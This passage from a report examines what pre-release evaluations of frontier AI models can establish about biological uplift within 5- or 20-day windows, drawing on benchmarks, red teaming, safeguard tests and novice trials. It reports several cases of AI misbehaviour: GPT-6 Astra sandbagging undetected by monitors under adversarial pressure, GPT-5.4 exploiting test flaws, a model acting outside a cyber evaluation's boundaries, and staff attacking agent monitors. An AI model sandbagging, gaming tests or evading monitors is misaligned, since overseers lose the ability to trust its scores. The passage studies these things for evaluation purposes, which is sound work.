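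Anthropic also had to interpret a surprising result on the RNA task, where Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview at predicting how well a whole set of sequences would work. Anthropic then looked only at the top 5% of sequences, where Opus 4.8 did much worse. This measure is sound because a real project would build only the most promising sequences. However, Anthropic added it after seeing a result that did not fit, and a developer that can choose its measure afterwards has some freedom to reach the conclusion it expected. Agreeing on the measures before the window opens would avoid this problem.

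A high score on an agent task is generally stronger evidence than a high score on a question set, because the model has to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. However, agent tasks only test work done on a computer. A low score can have a trivial cause. GPT-5.5, for example, lost marks on some tasks because it indented its code incorrectly.

### More attempts and better elicitation

Repeated attempts also show what a persistent user might get out of a model. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Anthropic scores its long virology tasks by the best of five attempts. This score suits a user who can recognise the right answer, but it is too high for a novice who cannot and would have to try all five in the laboratory.

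Anthropic also tests several snapshots of each model, including helpful-only versions, and reports the highest score among them. This makes a false negative less likely, but it can slightly overstate ability because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

Better elicitation can raise scores further, but evaluators often cannot tell in advance what will work. On the gene therapy task, Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 by reasoning alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it could also use an existing AI model of proteins, it scored 0.831. When it received public data to train such a model itself, it scored between 0.746 and 0.783, less than by reasoning alone. An evaluator who had tried only the last setup would have underestimated the model's ability.

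The gains can be much larger. In one AI research task, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its performance when Anthropic replaced its standard scaffolding with an experimental version. The task didn't involve biology, but it shows that a first score can be far below what a model can do. On the RNA task, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both improved on most measures when Anthropic gave them eight reports from earlier attempts and extended the time limit to 24 hours.

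A model might also hide its ability. In adversarial tests where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. This is not evidence that Astra does so on its own initiative, but it means that a low score and a clean monitoring record together do not prove that a model lacks an ability.

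### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that evaluators can no longer use it to tell them apart. If one model gets 97 out of 100 questions right and another gets 98, the evaluator cannot tell which is better, because each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Even a much more capable successor could score only two or three points higher.

A rule-out test can stop being useful long before that. The virology test can still rank Mythos Preview against other models because Mythos Preview gets about 43% of the questions wrong. But every model in the table scores more than twice the expert average, so the test cannot clear any of them. The six Faculty tasks stopped being useful as a rule-out test when Opus 4.6 crossed all six lower thresholds.

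When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its higher threshold at the time concerned help for state weapons programmes. It considered its automated tests for that threshold largely saturated and relied mainly on expert red teaming and trials with people instead. As models improve, the fast tests therefore become less informative, and the decision depends more on the slow ones. An evaluator given the same amount of time each year will learn less, unless someone builds harder tests.

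An evaluator cannot prepare a new test in a week. Someone has to find data that no model has seen in training, write the tasks, check the grading and recruit people for comparison. Dyno's 57 human results built up over several years, and its gene therapy task still has no human comparison. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, human experts had completed only part of a new bioinformatics test. On that part, the model scored 73.2% and the experts scored 62.3%. Anthropic has not published how long it took to build these tests.

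Developers also have to choose which tests to replace. Anthropic applies CB-1 safeguards to its new leading models anyway, so it has focused on harder tests for novel weapons. That makes sense for its own release decisions, but a government may also want to know how much a model helps novices, perhaps because an open-weight model of similar ability is coming. It may have to build tests for that itself.

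### Expert red teaming

Expert red teaming can cover questions that have no answer key. Specialists spend hours or days asking the model about problems in their fields, and usually write an assessment of its ideas. One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing the design of biological weapons with Opus 4.5 and found that, unlike earlier models, it produced some creative ideas that seemed credible. Anthropic called this a preliminary early warning sign and planned further tests.

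More than a dozen experts tested Opus 4.6. They found it useful for summarising research and producing many ideas quickly, but it rarely went beyond the published literature. It also invented citations and was poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic does not say how many hours the experts spent. CAISI completed its own red teaming of each model within one week.

An evaluator has to recruit the experts before access begins and make sure they are cleared to discuss any sensitive topics. The experts also need a helpful-only version of the model. Three SecureBio scientists questioned GPT-5.5 for about seven hours each, but it refused so often in two of their fields that they could not establish the extent of its knowledge. SecureBio's experts had a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it gave other experts meaningful help but still needed human judgement.

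Evaluators can make this kind of testing more objective by using unpublished research. A SecureBio expert described a set of samples and a research aim to GPT-5.5, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. It could not have copied the plan from the literature, so the match is good evidence of scientific ability.

One credible idea is enough to raise concern, although nobody tests it in a laboratory, so the expert may be wrong about whether it would work. If the experts find nothing, how much weight that result deserves depends on who they were, what they asked and how long they had. Three people with seven hours each can cover only a small part of biology.

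Because red teaming takes longer than automated tests, Anthropic red-teamed an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Opus 4.6. It then compared automated scores to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model. This is a sensible way to start early, but it works only if the automated tests can still detect a difference. Anthropic had found that many of the harder ones were no longer very informative, so it could have missed an important improvement between the two versions.

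Anthropic skipped red teaming and trials for Opus 4.8. Its automated tests suggested that the model was no more dangerous than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already put through the full set of tests and judged to be below CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly finds that model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

This shortcut can save weeks, but developers can use it only for models weaker than one they have already tested fully. Even then, a weaker model may be better at one dangerous skill. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests, DNA screening and RNA prediction, and Anthropic had to investigate both results before dismissing them.

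### Safeguard tests

BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, has 542 prompts chosen by experts. Some are harmless, to check whether a model refuses too much. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless to biologists. SecureBio does not say how long the test takes, but 542 prompts should take hours rather than days.

Scheduling the test is harder than running it. SecureBio ran the BioTIER test on GPT-5.5 before release, but OpenAI had switched off the external filters so that SecureBio could measure the model's capabilities. The result could not show how well the released product would refuse high-risk prompts. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had released it to selected organisations. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. This result was more useful, but it came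 too late to influence the limited release. To get it in time, evaluators need access to two versions before launch, one with the filters on and one without.

A fixed list of prompts shows how a product responds to those prompts, but not how well its safeguards resist someone determined to get past them. Testers have found weaknesses in the safeguards of leading models, and finding them takes time. SecureBio did not systematically test GPT-5.5's safeguards against such attempts during its week with the model.

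When testers find a weakness, the developer has to fix it, and someone then has to check that the fix works and does not block legitimate research. For Astra, OpenAI used internal and external testers, fixed the weaknesses they found, then reran attacks from earlier rounds to make sure they no longer worked. It also ran new automated attacks. It has not published how long each round took. OpenAI also trained Astra to be able to refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk, so an evaluator with an ordinary account would see only one of the model's settings.

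This search has no natural end, unlike a question set. Anthropic continues it after release by paying outsiders to report weaknesses and by monitoring for misuse. An evaluator who finds nothing in the time available should therefore report how many skilled people tried, for how long, and against which version.

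## Trials with people, which take months

None of the quick tests involves the kind of person evaluators worry about. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group the model and another only the internet, then set both the same task. This also captures things that question sets and red teaming miss, such as whether novices ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and can physically carry out instructions.

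*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, with 153 participants and eight weeks of sessions.

### From ethics approval to a result

Before a laboratory trial starts, an ethics board has to approve the plan and a biosafety committee has to approve the work. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran one such trial, reports that both approved it. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that nobody could combine the results into something dangerous. They also publicly registered their main outcome in advance, which made it harder to switch to a more flattering one later. For studies where non-experts write plans on paper, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for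 CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends deciding beforehand which steps the plan has to cover.

The team then recruited people around Boston who were free for the whole period and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology-related subjects, so "novice" means new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models.

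Next, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the internet group. If volunteers could choose their group, the more confident ones might all pick the models, and their advantage would look like uplift.

The task period ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The internet group could use search engines and YouTube, but the team blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, warns that people in a comparison group may use AI at home or pick up advice from participants with AI access. In this trial, four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

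Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them, so the scientists who scored them did not know which group each came from. Participants knew whether they had a model. After the sessions ended, but before learning who was in which group, the team lowered the pass mark for one task because it had given participants too little material to reach the original mark.

The team published its results on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the study, says in a post for METR (2026) that the project took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He thinks the next one could go faster, because the team spent much of that time working out how to run such a trial. He also thinks the main obstacle to more trials is finding people who can organise them well, since a trial costs about as much as building a leading biology question set.

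### What the laboratory trial found

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models managed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the models.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
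| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant when everyone was included. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference. People with models also finished that task about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, the group with models did better on all but one.

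So few people completed the core tasks that the team later combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. Using this model, the team estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. The team chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so the result deserves less weight than the outcome registered in advance.

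The result surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had expected 27% of participants with models to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. Participants with models considered them less useful by week eight than they had in week two, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

### How many people a trial needs

With nine full successes in total, one or two lucky people could have reversed the order of the groups. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

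$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

If the model doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the top of the fraction is 7.84 × 0.176 and the bottom is 0.066 squared, which gives about 317 people per group, or 634 in all. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which detects only improvement and would need about 250 people per group, but their groups had only 76 and 77 people. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12.4%.

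Based on pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group are enough to detect a gap that large, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected.

Putting 634 people through the same laboratory, one intake after another, would take about 33 weeks. An easier task would need fewer people, about 40 per group if 30% succeed without the model and 60% with it. But the easier task is also further from making a virus, which takes more than being able to grow cells.

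A small trial can reveal a very large effect, but evaluators should not treat a model as harmless because a small trial found no effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what effects a small study has the statistical power to detect. Without that information, "no significant uplift" could mean that the model doesn't help or that the study had too few people to show that it does.

### The same generation of models, on a computer

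*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with mostly the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants worked entirely on a computer on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding and agent tasks. They usually did one task each and never switched groups.

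After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimated that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high as without them.

Novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test with models and 5.1% without. Those with models also beat the expert average of 22.2%, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, but the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which the internet group would otherwise have had to find, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

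The study has weaknesses. The written results are based on only ten people, and some participants had experience in testing or prompting models, which makes them better at using AI than most novices. The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with models didn't indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards, but this figure is based on what people happened to write in their answers, so some may have had trouble without mentioning it.

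Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. A trial measures the model and its user together, so it may underestimate what a more skilled user could do with the same model.

### From a score to a risk

Turner's 2026 review, a preprint, examines the gap between benchmark scores and real-world risk, drawing on hundreds of papers about benchmarks, uplift trials, DNA screening and developers' safety frameworks. Results for mid-2025 models illustrate this gap. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model in the original study of the Virology Capabilities Test scored 43.8% on its own, while novices with models of that generation scored 27.7%. In the laboratory, novices with such models did no better on the main outcome than novices without them.

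Even the laboratory trial left out much of a real weapons project. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process, which makes success look easier than it would be. But a determined group could take longer than eight weeks, practise more with the models or build tools around them. METR says it is not yet clear whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate what would happen in the real world.

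These trials also cover only novices. A trial of whether AI helps experts design something new would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score original research. Evaluators can learn little about the risk from experts from a reassuring result for novices.

### How the result aged

The laboratory trial is still the best evidence about novices in a laboratory, but developers have since replaced its models several times. On the first day, participants had o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The team added GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the last session. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, about 15 months after the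 last session.

The participants' notebooks and chat records offer some clues about how much that matters. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the DNA task, where people first had to choose the right materials and method, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several options, including wrong ones. Only 29 used a workable combination and method in their final attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

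If better advice had led all 60 to choose correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This calculation assumes that the people who chose wrongly had the same manual skill as the others, which nobody can check, but it shows that bad advice could have hidden a substantial effect on this task.

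Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. They expect that new trials could find more uplift. Their forecast is reasonable and is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models, but only another laboratory trial can test it.

The few trials with 2026 models are much smaller. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes a study of 20 novices. They had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's model Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. They did no laboratory work. The median score was zero with both models, and Reflection concluded that neither gives novices material help.

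The study only weakly supports that conclusion. It apparently had no internet-only group, so it could compare the two models but not measure uplift from either. Reflection itself says the results are not statistically significant and include a large outlier. The low scores suggest that most novices cannot get a workable plan out of these models in an afternoon, but they don't show what novices could do in a month. Anthropic's 16-hour exercise with expert teams and Mythos 5.2 also used a 2026 model, but it relied on participants' guesses about how they would have done without the model.

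### Ways to get an answer sooner

METR's post proposes running a large trial about every six months, independent of any launch, with quick tests for each model in between. This would keep the evidence much more current, but many models would still launch without having been in a trial. Suppose a trial starts every January and July, the sessions take eight weeks, and the analysis takes another eight, about a third as long as the analysis took in 2025. A model released just after one trial begins would wait six months for the next, and the results would arrive almost ten months after its launch.

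The post acknowledges that this works only when a developer can still tighten safeguards after release and when a few months of higher risk are tolerable. It does not work for open-weight models. Even for a hosted model, ten months may be long enough for an open-weight model to catch up with it.

It also mentions a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models come out. Getting enough people on each model would be difficult. If 20 people start each week, split evenly between the model and the internet, reaching 317 per group takes 32 weeks, and several newer models will have appeared by then. Researchers could combine the results for successive models, but the average might hide a jump in the latest one. The 2025 trial had a similar problem because participants could switch freely between models.

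Continuous trials would also need versions of each model without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, because a trial on today's public products would partly measure those filters. Hong and colleagues used such versions. Turner ran into the filters when he asked AI agents to check the facts in his review. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he ended up checking the review himself.

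Regular trials could also make the quick tests more useful. If evaluators ran the same quick tests on every model that went through a trial, they could learn which scores go with real uplift and use them to judge a new model within days. This would suit a short window best, but it needs several trials with models of different ability. The 2025 trial is only one data point, with no clear effect, so it can't establish how scores relate to uplift. The trials would also have to be similar enough to compare, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds virtually no established standards for running them. The relationship could also change if users get better at working with AI, or if a new model is strong in a skill the tests don't cover.

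Evaluators could get some evidence sooner by using records from past trials. They could put the questions that novices asked to a new model and check whether its advice is right. Unlike questions written by experts, these reflect how badly novices phrase things. The method works best for single steps, because a better first answer would have changed the novice's later questions. It also cannot show whether anyone could follow the advice in the lab.

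In *Biorisk-gym*, a student hackathon project, Dalal, Kasarla and Laino (2026) suggest turning records of successful participants into a checklist of the information a novice needs. They point out that the checklist would be dangerous if it leaked and would rest on only a few successes. The 2025 trial had only four full successes with models.

The remaining option is a shorter trial in which novices write plans on paper, which takes hours. An evaluator who has already recruited participants, secured approval and agreed on the scoring could run one in a week or two. Graders can also give partial credit, which may reveal differences that a pass-or-fail score would miss. But this does not test whether the plan works or whether its author could carry it out. The mid-2025 models gave novices a large advantage on computer-based tasks but no clear advantage on the main laboratory outcome, so a good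 score on paper is at most a reason to investigate further.

Laboratory trials can be short as well. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), participants had three days for a simple procedure and could start again if they failed. A study with so few participants cannot reliably estimate uplift, and the paper argues for describing how people behave instead. By watching a handful of novices, evaluators can learn within a week where a model misleads people or gets them past a step that used to stop everyone.

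## Scheduling the work before, during and after the window

Evaluators cannot fit a laboratory trial with hundreds of people between first access and launch, even if the developer gives them a month. Most of the faster tests will fit if they have everything ready when access begins and start the slowest steps early.

### Before access opens

Evaluators can't log in until they have a legal agreement with the developer. CAISI has standing agreements with developers, so it doesn't have to negotiate terms for each model. Experts from other agencies give it feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. For evaluators who still have to negotiate terms, Charnock and colleagues recommend following a published access standard and having one person at the developer coordinate the evaluation.

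The agreement also has to settle who may publish what. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Such a review takes days at the end of the schedule, when evaluators have the least time. A government evaluator can ease this time pressure by agreeing in advance that it may brief its ministers at once and publish later.

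Confidentiality rules should also be set up early. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Such rules let an evaluator bring in a specialist at short notice, because everyone already knows what that person may see.

Specialists are harder to schedule. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says outside testing is particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. Launch dates can move, so evaluators should book more of these experts than they expect to need.

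Evaluators can then rehearse the whole evaluation on the developer's current public model. A rehearsal exposes tasks with missing files or unfair scoring, and it produces scores to compare the new model with. Evaluators can also install Codex, OpenAI's software for running models as agents, long before they see the new model. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks outside testers to run at least a baseline through Codex. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR a guide to setting up the software.

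It is also a chance to check that the test environment is closed off. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. Biological agent tasks need the same care. For example, a model asked to plan a DNA order should not be able to contact a real supplier.

### What can run at the same time

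On the first day, evaluators check that the helpful-only version answers questions the public version refuses, that the tools run, and that they can send as many requests as the developer promised. They then run a few tasks from start to finish, because a wrong setting could spoil days of results.

After that, one team can measure capabilities on the helpful-only version while another tests safeguards on the version the public will get. Experts can question the model while the automated tasks run, and staff can read the transcripts as they come in.

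Other steps have to happen in order. Evaluators need to find a good set-up before the main run, or they will have to repeat the run with a better one. They need the full results to finish the analysis, the developer needs to see the findings before it can respond, and the final version has to be ready before anyone can recheck it. This sequence sets the minimum length of the evaluation. Extra staff can speed up individual steps, such as reading transcripts, but they can't remove the waiting between steps.

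Evaluators can shorten one part of the process by passing on serious findings as soon as they confirm them. If they find and report a way around the filters on day 4 of a 20-day window, the developer has more than three weeks to fix it, compared with about one week if they save it for a draft report on day 15.

### How long the main run takes

Developers usually limit how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) an evaluator can use per minute. At full speed, the running time of a set of agent tasks is

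$$\text{time}=\frac{\text{tasks}\times\text{attempts per task}\times\text{tokens per attempt}}{\text{tokens per minute}}$$

Suppose an evaluator has 50 tasks, makes ten attempts at each and uses 5 million tokens per attempt, for a total of 2.5 billion tokens. At 500,000 tokens a minute, the run takes 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days of continuous running if nothing fails. The table shows how the time changes with the plan.

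| Plan | Tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, ten attempts each | 2.5 billion | 3.5 days |
| Same, with one attempt in five repeated after a technical failure | 3 billion | 4.2 days |
| Same as the first, on two versions of the model | 5 billion | 6.9 days |
| Three attempts per task instead of ten | 750 million | 25 hours |
| Ten attempts, with 50 million tokens per attempt | 25 billion | 35 days |

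Cutting the number of attempts saves the most time, but evaluators may then miss tasks that a model completes only occasionally. A model with a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 14% chance in three.

The last row matters because a larger token budget can greatly raise scores. In a UK AISI cyber test that OpenAI cites, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. Biological tasks may benefit less, but evaluators who test only a smaller budget won't know how well the model does with a larger one.

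A higher token limit would help only up to a point. If one attempt takes 24 hours, the run takes at least 24 hours even if the evaluator runs every attempt at once. People also have to read the transcripts. At ten minutes each, 500 transcripts take 83 hours, or about two days' work for a team of five.

Skipping human review can badly distort a result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

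### The same model in 5 days and in 20

Suppose access opens on a Monday morning, the evaluators have done all the preparation described above, and the developer launches on the Monday after the window closes. The limit is 500,000 tokens a minute in both cases, and the days in the table are working days.

| Work | 5-day window | 20-day window |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming access, trial runs, question sets | Day 1 | Days 1–2 |
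| Comparing set-ups | – | Days 3–5 |
| Main run of 50 agent tasks | Days 2–3, three attempts each | Days 6–9, ten attempts each |
| Larger token budgets and repeats | Day 3, failed attempts only | Days 10–12 |
| Expert red teaming | Days 2–3 | Days 3–12 |
| Novices writing plans on paper | – | Days 3–12 |
| Safeguard tests | Days 2–3, fixed prompts only | Days 3–15, including open-ended attacks |
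| Analysis and draft report | Day 4 | Days 13–15 |
| Developer's response | Day 5 | Days 16–17 |
| Recheck on the release version, including repaired safeguards | – | Days 18–19 |
| Final report | Day 5 | Day 20 |

With 20 days, the evaluators can try four set-ups on ten of the tasks, with three attempts at each. This takes 600 million tokens, or 20 hours, and leaves time to study why one set-up worked better than another. After the main run, they can take ten tasks where the model came close and give it five attempts at each with 50 million tokens. Those 50 attempts use as many tokens as the main run, but they can run over a weekend.

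The longer schedule also leaves time to attack the safeguards thoroughly. Two 2026 exercises listed by METR give an idea of how long this takes. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found several new weaknesses. The comparison is loose because these systems monitor agents inside the company rather than filter biology questions from the public, but skilled people were still finding problems after the first few days.

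Evaluators with only five days have to accept the developer's recommended set-up. They make fewer attempts, don't try larger token budgets, skip the study with novices and never test the version that the developer releases. If they find something serious, the developer has a few days to act on it. That may be enough to tighten a filter or postpone the launch, but probably not to retrain the model.

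Their report can still be useful if it is clear about these limits. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes between claims about what a model can do, how well safeguards hold up, and how two models compare under the same conditions. Five days suit a comparison best, since the evaluators can use the same tasks and settings as in their rehearsal with the older model. An honest summary might read:

> We tested the March 2 checkpoint, not the released version, for five working days. With the developer's recommended set-up and three attempts per task, the model completed 21 of 50 tasks at least once. The previous model completed 17 under the same conditions, and the difference could be due to chance. The new model may be able to do more with other tools, a larger budget or more attempts. It refused 93% of a fixed list of dangerous requests, but we did not test whether a determined user could get past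 the safeguards.

The evaluators could also report any danger they found, but they could say that the model lacks a dangerous ability only if it failed a rule-out test by a wide margin.

After 20 days, the evaluators could say whether scores were still rising with larger budgets, how many skilled people had attacked the safeguards and for how long, and whether the developer's fixes worked. They could also say how closely the released version matched the one they had tested. They still could not say how well novices would perform in a laboratory, and they would have only expert opinion on whether the model could help design a new agent.

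For a model that is plainly weaker than one the evaluators have already tested in full, five days may be plenty.

### How access and time depend on each other

The two schedules assume that evaluators can use a helpful-only version of the model and see its reasoning. Some evaluators get less access, and a few could get much more. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access, each adding to the one before.

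| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Ask questions, read its reasoning, use checkpoints and helpful-only versions, switch filters on and off | The standing instructions the model receives, which topics its training data left out, how the safeguards work, and general statements about the company's own results | At least 20 business days |
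| AL2 ("grey-box") | Train it further on their own data, adjust how it chooses words, see the probability of each word and the filters' responses | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests, and the settings and tools of the released product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Inspect and change its internal workings, test the filters separately | Full internal reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data, the exact points at which filters block a request | More than 20 business days |

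They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large gains in capability, and AL3 for even larger gains where the release decision depends on the evaluation. They believe the levels match three standards of access in the EU Code of Practice, but admit the Code is open to interpretation.

A one-week evaluation is too short even for AL1, whatever access evaluators have, because the paper's table sets a minimum of 20 business days for that level. The paper says in its text that AL1 evaluators have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but the paper elsewhere treats 20 business days as enough for both. The description of too little time fits what evaluators usually get today better than it fits the proposed level.

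Charnock and colleagues argue that extra information is worth less in a short window because evaluators can't read and use it all, and that evaluators typically need more time to benefit from deeper access. But they also argue that deeper access or better information can partly make up for a lack of time. These claims can both be true because some kinds of access reduce the evaluators' work, while others add to it.

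Access to a model's word probabilities can save evaluators work. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time, an evaluator would normally have to ask the question many times to estimate that figure, but can read it from the probabilities after asking once. The saving is smaller for models that reason before they answer, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning, which can differ each time, and smaller still for agent tasks with hundreds of steps.

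If evaluators train the model further, they have to collect suitable data, check that the training hasn't damaged the model's other abilities and run the tests again. This could easily take up a whole five-day window. It is well worth doing when outsiders will be able to train the model themselves, as with open weights, but the evaluators would need a longer window or an early checkpoint. Studying a model's internal workings takes specialists even longer. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had done this with a closed model.

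Information from developers is useful in a short testing window if evaluators can use it quickly. A page on the recommended set-up can save a day of trial and error. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. A statement of this kind takes a minute to read and can warn evaluators if they have missed something. OpenAI and Anthropic have also told CAISI and UK AISI how their filters work and which weaknesses they already knew about, so the testers could look for others. A full breakdown of the training data would be hard to use within a week.

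For a five-day window, an evaluator should ask for a helpful-only version of the model, access to its reasoning, control over the filters, a set-up guide and a summary of the company's own results. The reasoning can reveal problems that a score does not. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those tests its reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being evaluated.

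Deeper access also carries security risks. Word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and details of the filters would help an attacker. Evaluators can reduce these risks by working on the developer's servers, so the model never leaves the company. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Charnock and colleagues expect such tools to help but think they still need to become more efficient and easier to use.

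### Early checkpoints and minor updates

Evaluators can gain weeks by starting before the model is finished. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside testers of o3 received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. It gave the US institute both, to evaluate o3's cyber and biological capabilities. Evaluators could use an early checkpoint to compare set-ups and do most of the red teaming. This would remove days 3 to 5 from the 20-day schedule and free the experts to help with safeguards.

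The drawback is that the developer may keep changing the model, so evaluators may have to repeat some tests. If the developer only adjusted the filters, evaluators need to redo only the safeguard tests. If it trained the model further or gave it new tools, they need to redo the capability tests as well. Developers should therefore provide a short list of changes with every new checkpoint.

Rechecking the final version on ten of the 50 agent tasks, with ten attempts at each, takes about 17 hours and uses 500 million tokens. But this can detect only a fairly large improvement. If the early checkpoint succeeded in 40% of its attempts, the final version would have to succeed in about 54% before the evaluators could be confident that it was better. They should decide beforehand how large an increase would make them repeat the full test. They should also have an expert spend a few hours with the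 final version, in case its ideas have improved in ways the automated tasks don't measure.

Evaluators can also save time by reusing results from an earlier model when the new one is only slightly different, and some reuse is unavoidable. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Three weeks later, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the company launched Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An evaluator who wanted 20 working days with each model would have had to test all four at once in late August.

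Small changes between models can add up without triggering a full test. If an evaluator skips the full test whenever a new model scores within 5 points of the one before it, four updates of 4 points each will leave the latest model 16 points above the last fully tested one. Evaluators can prevent this by comparing each model with the last fully tested one, and by running a full test at least once or twice a year regardless of the scores.

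### Evaluators inside the companies

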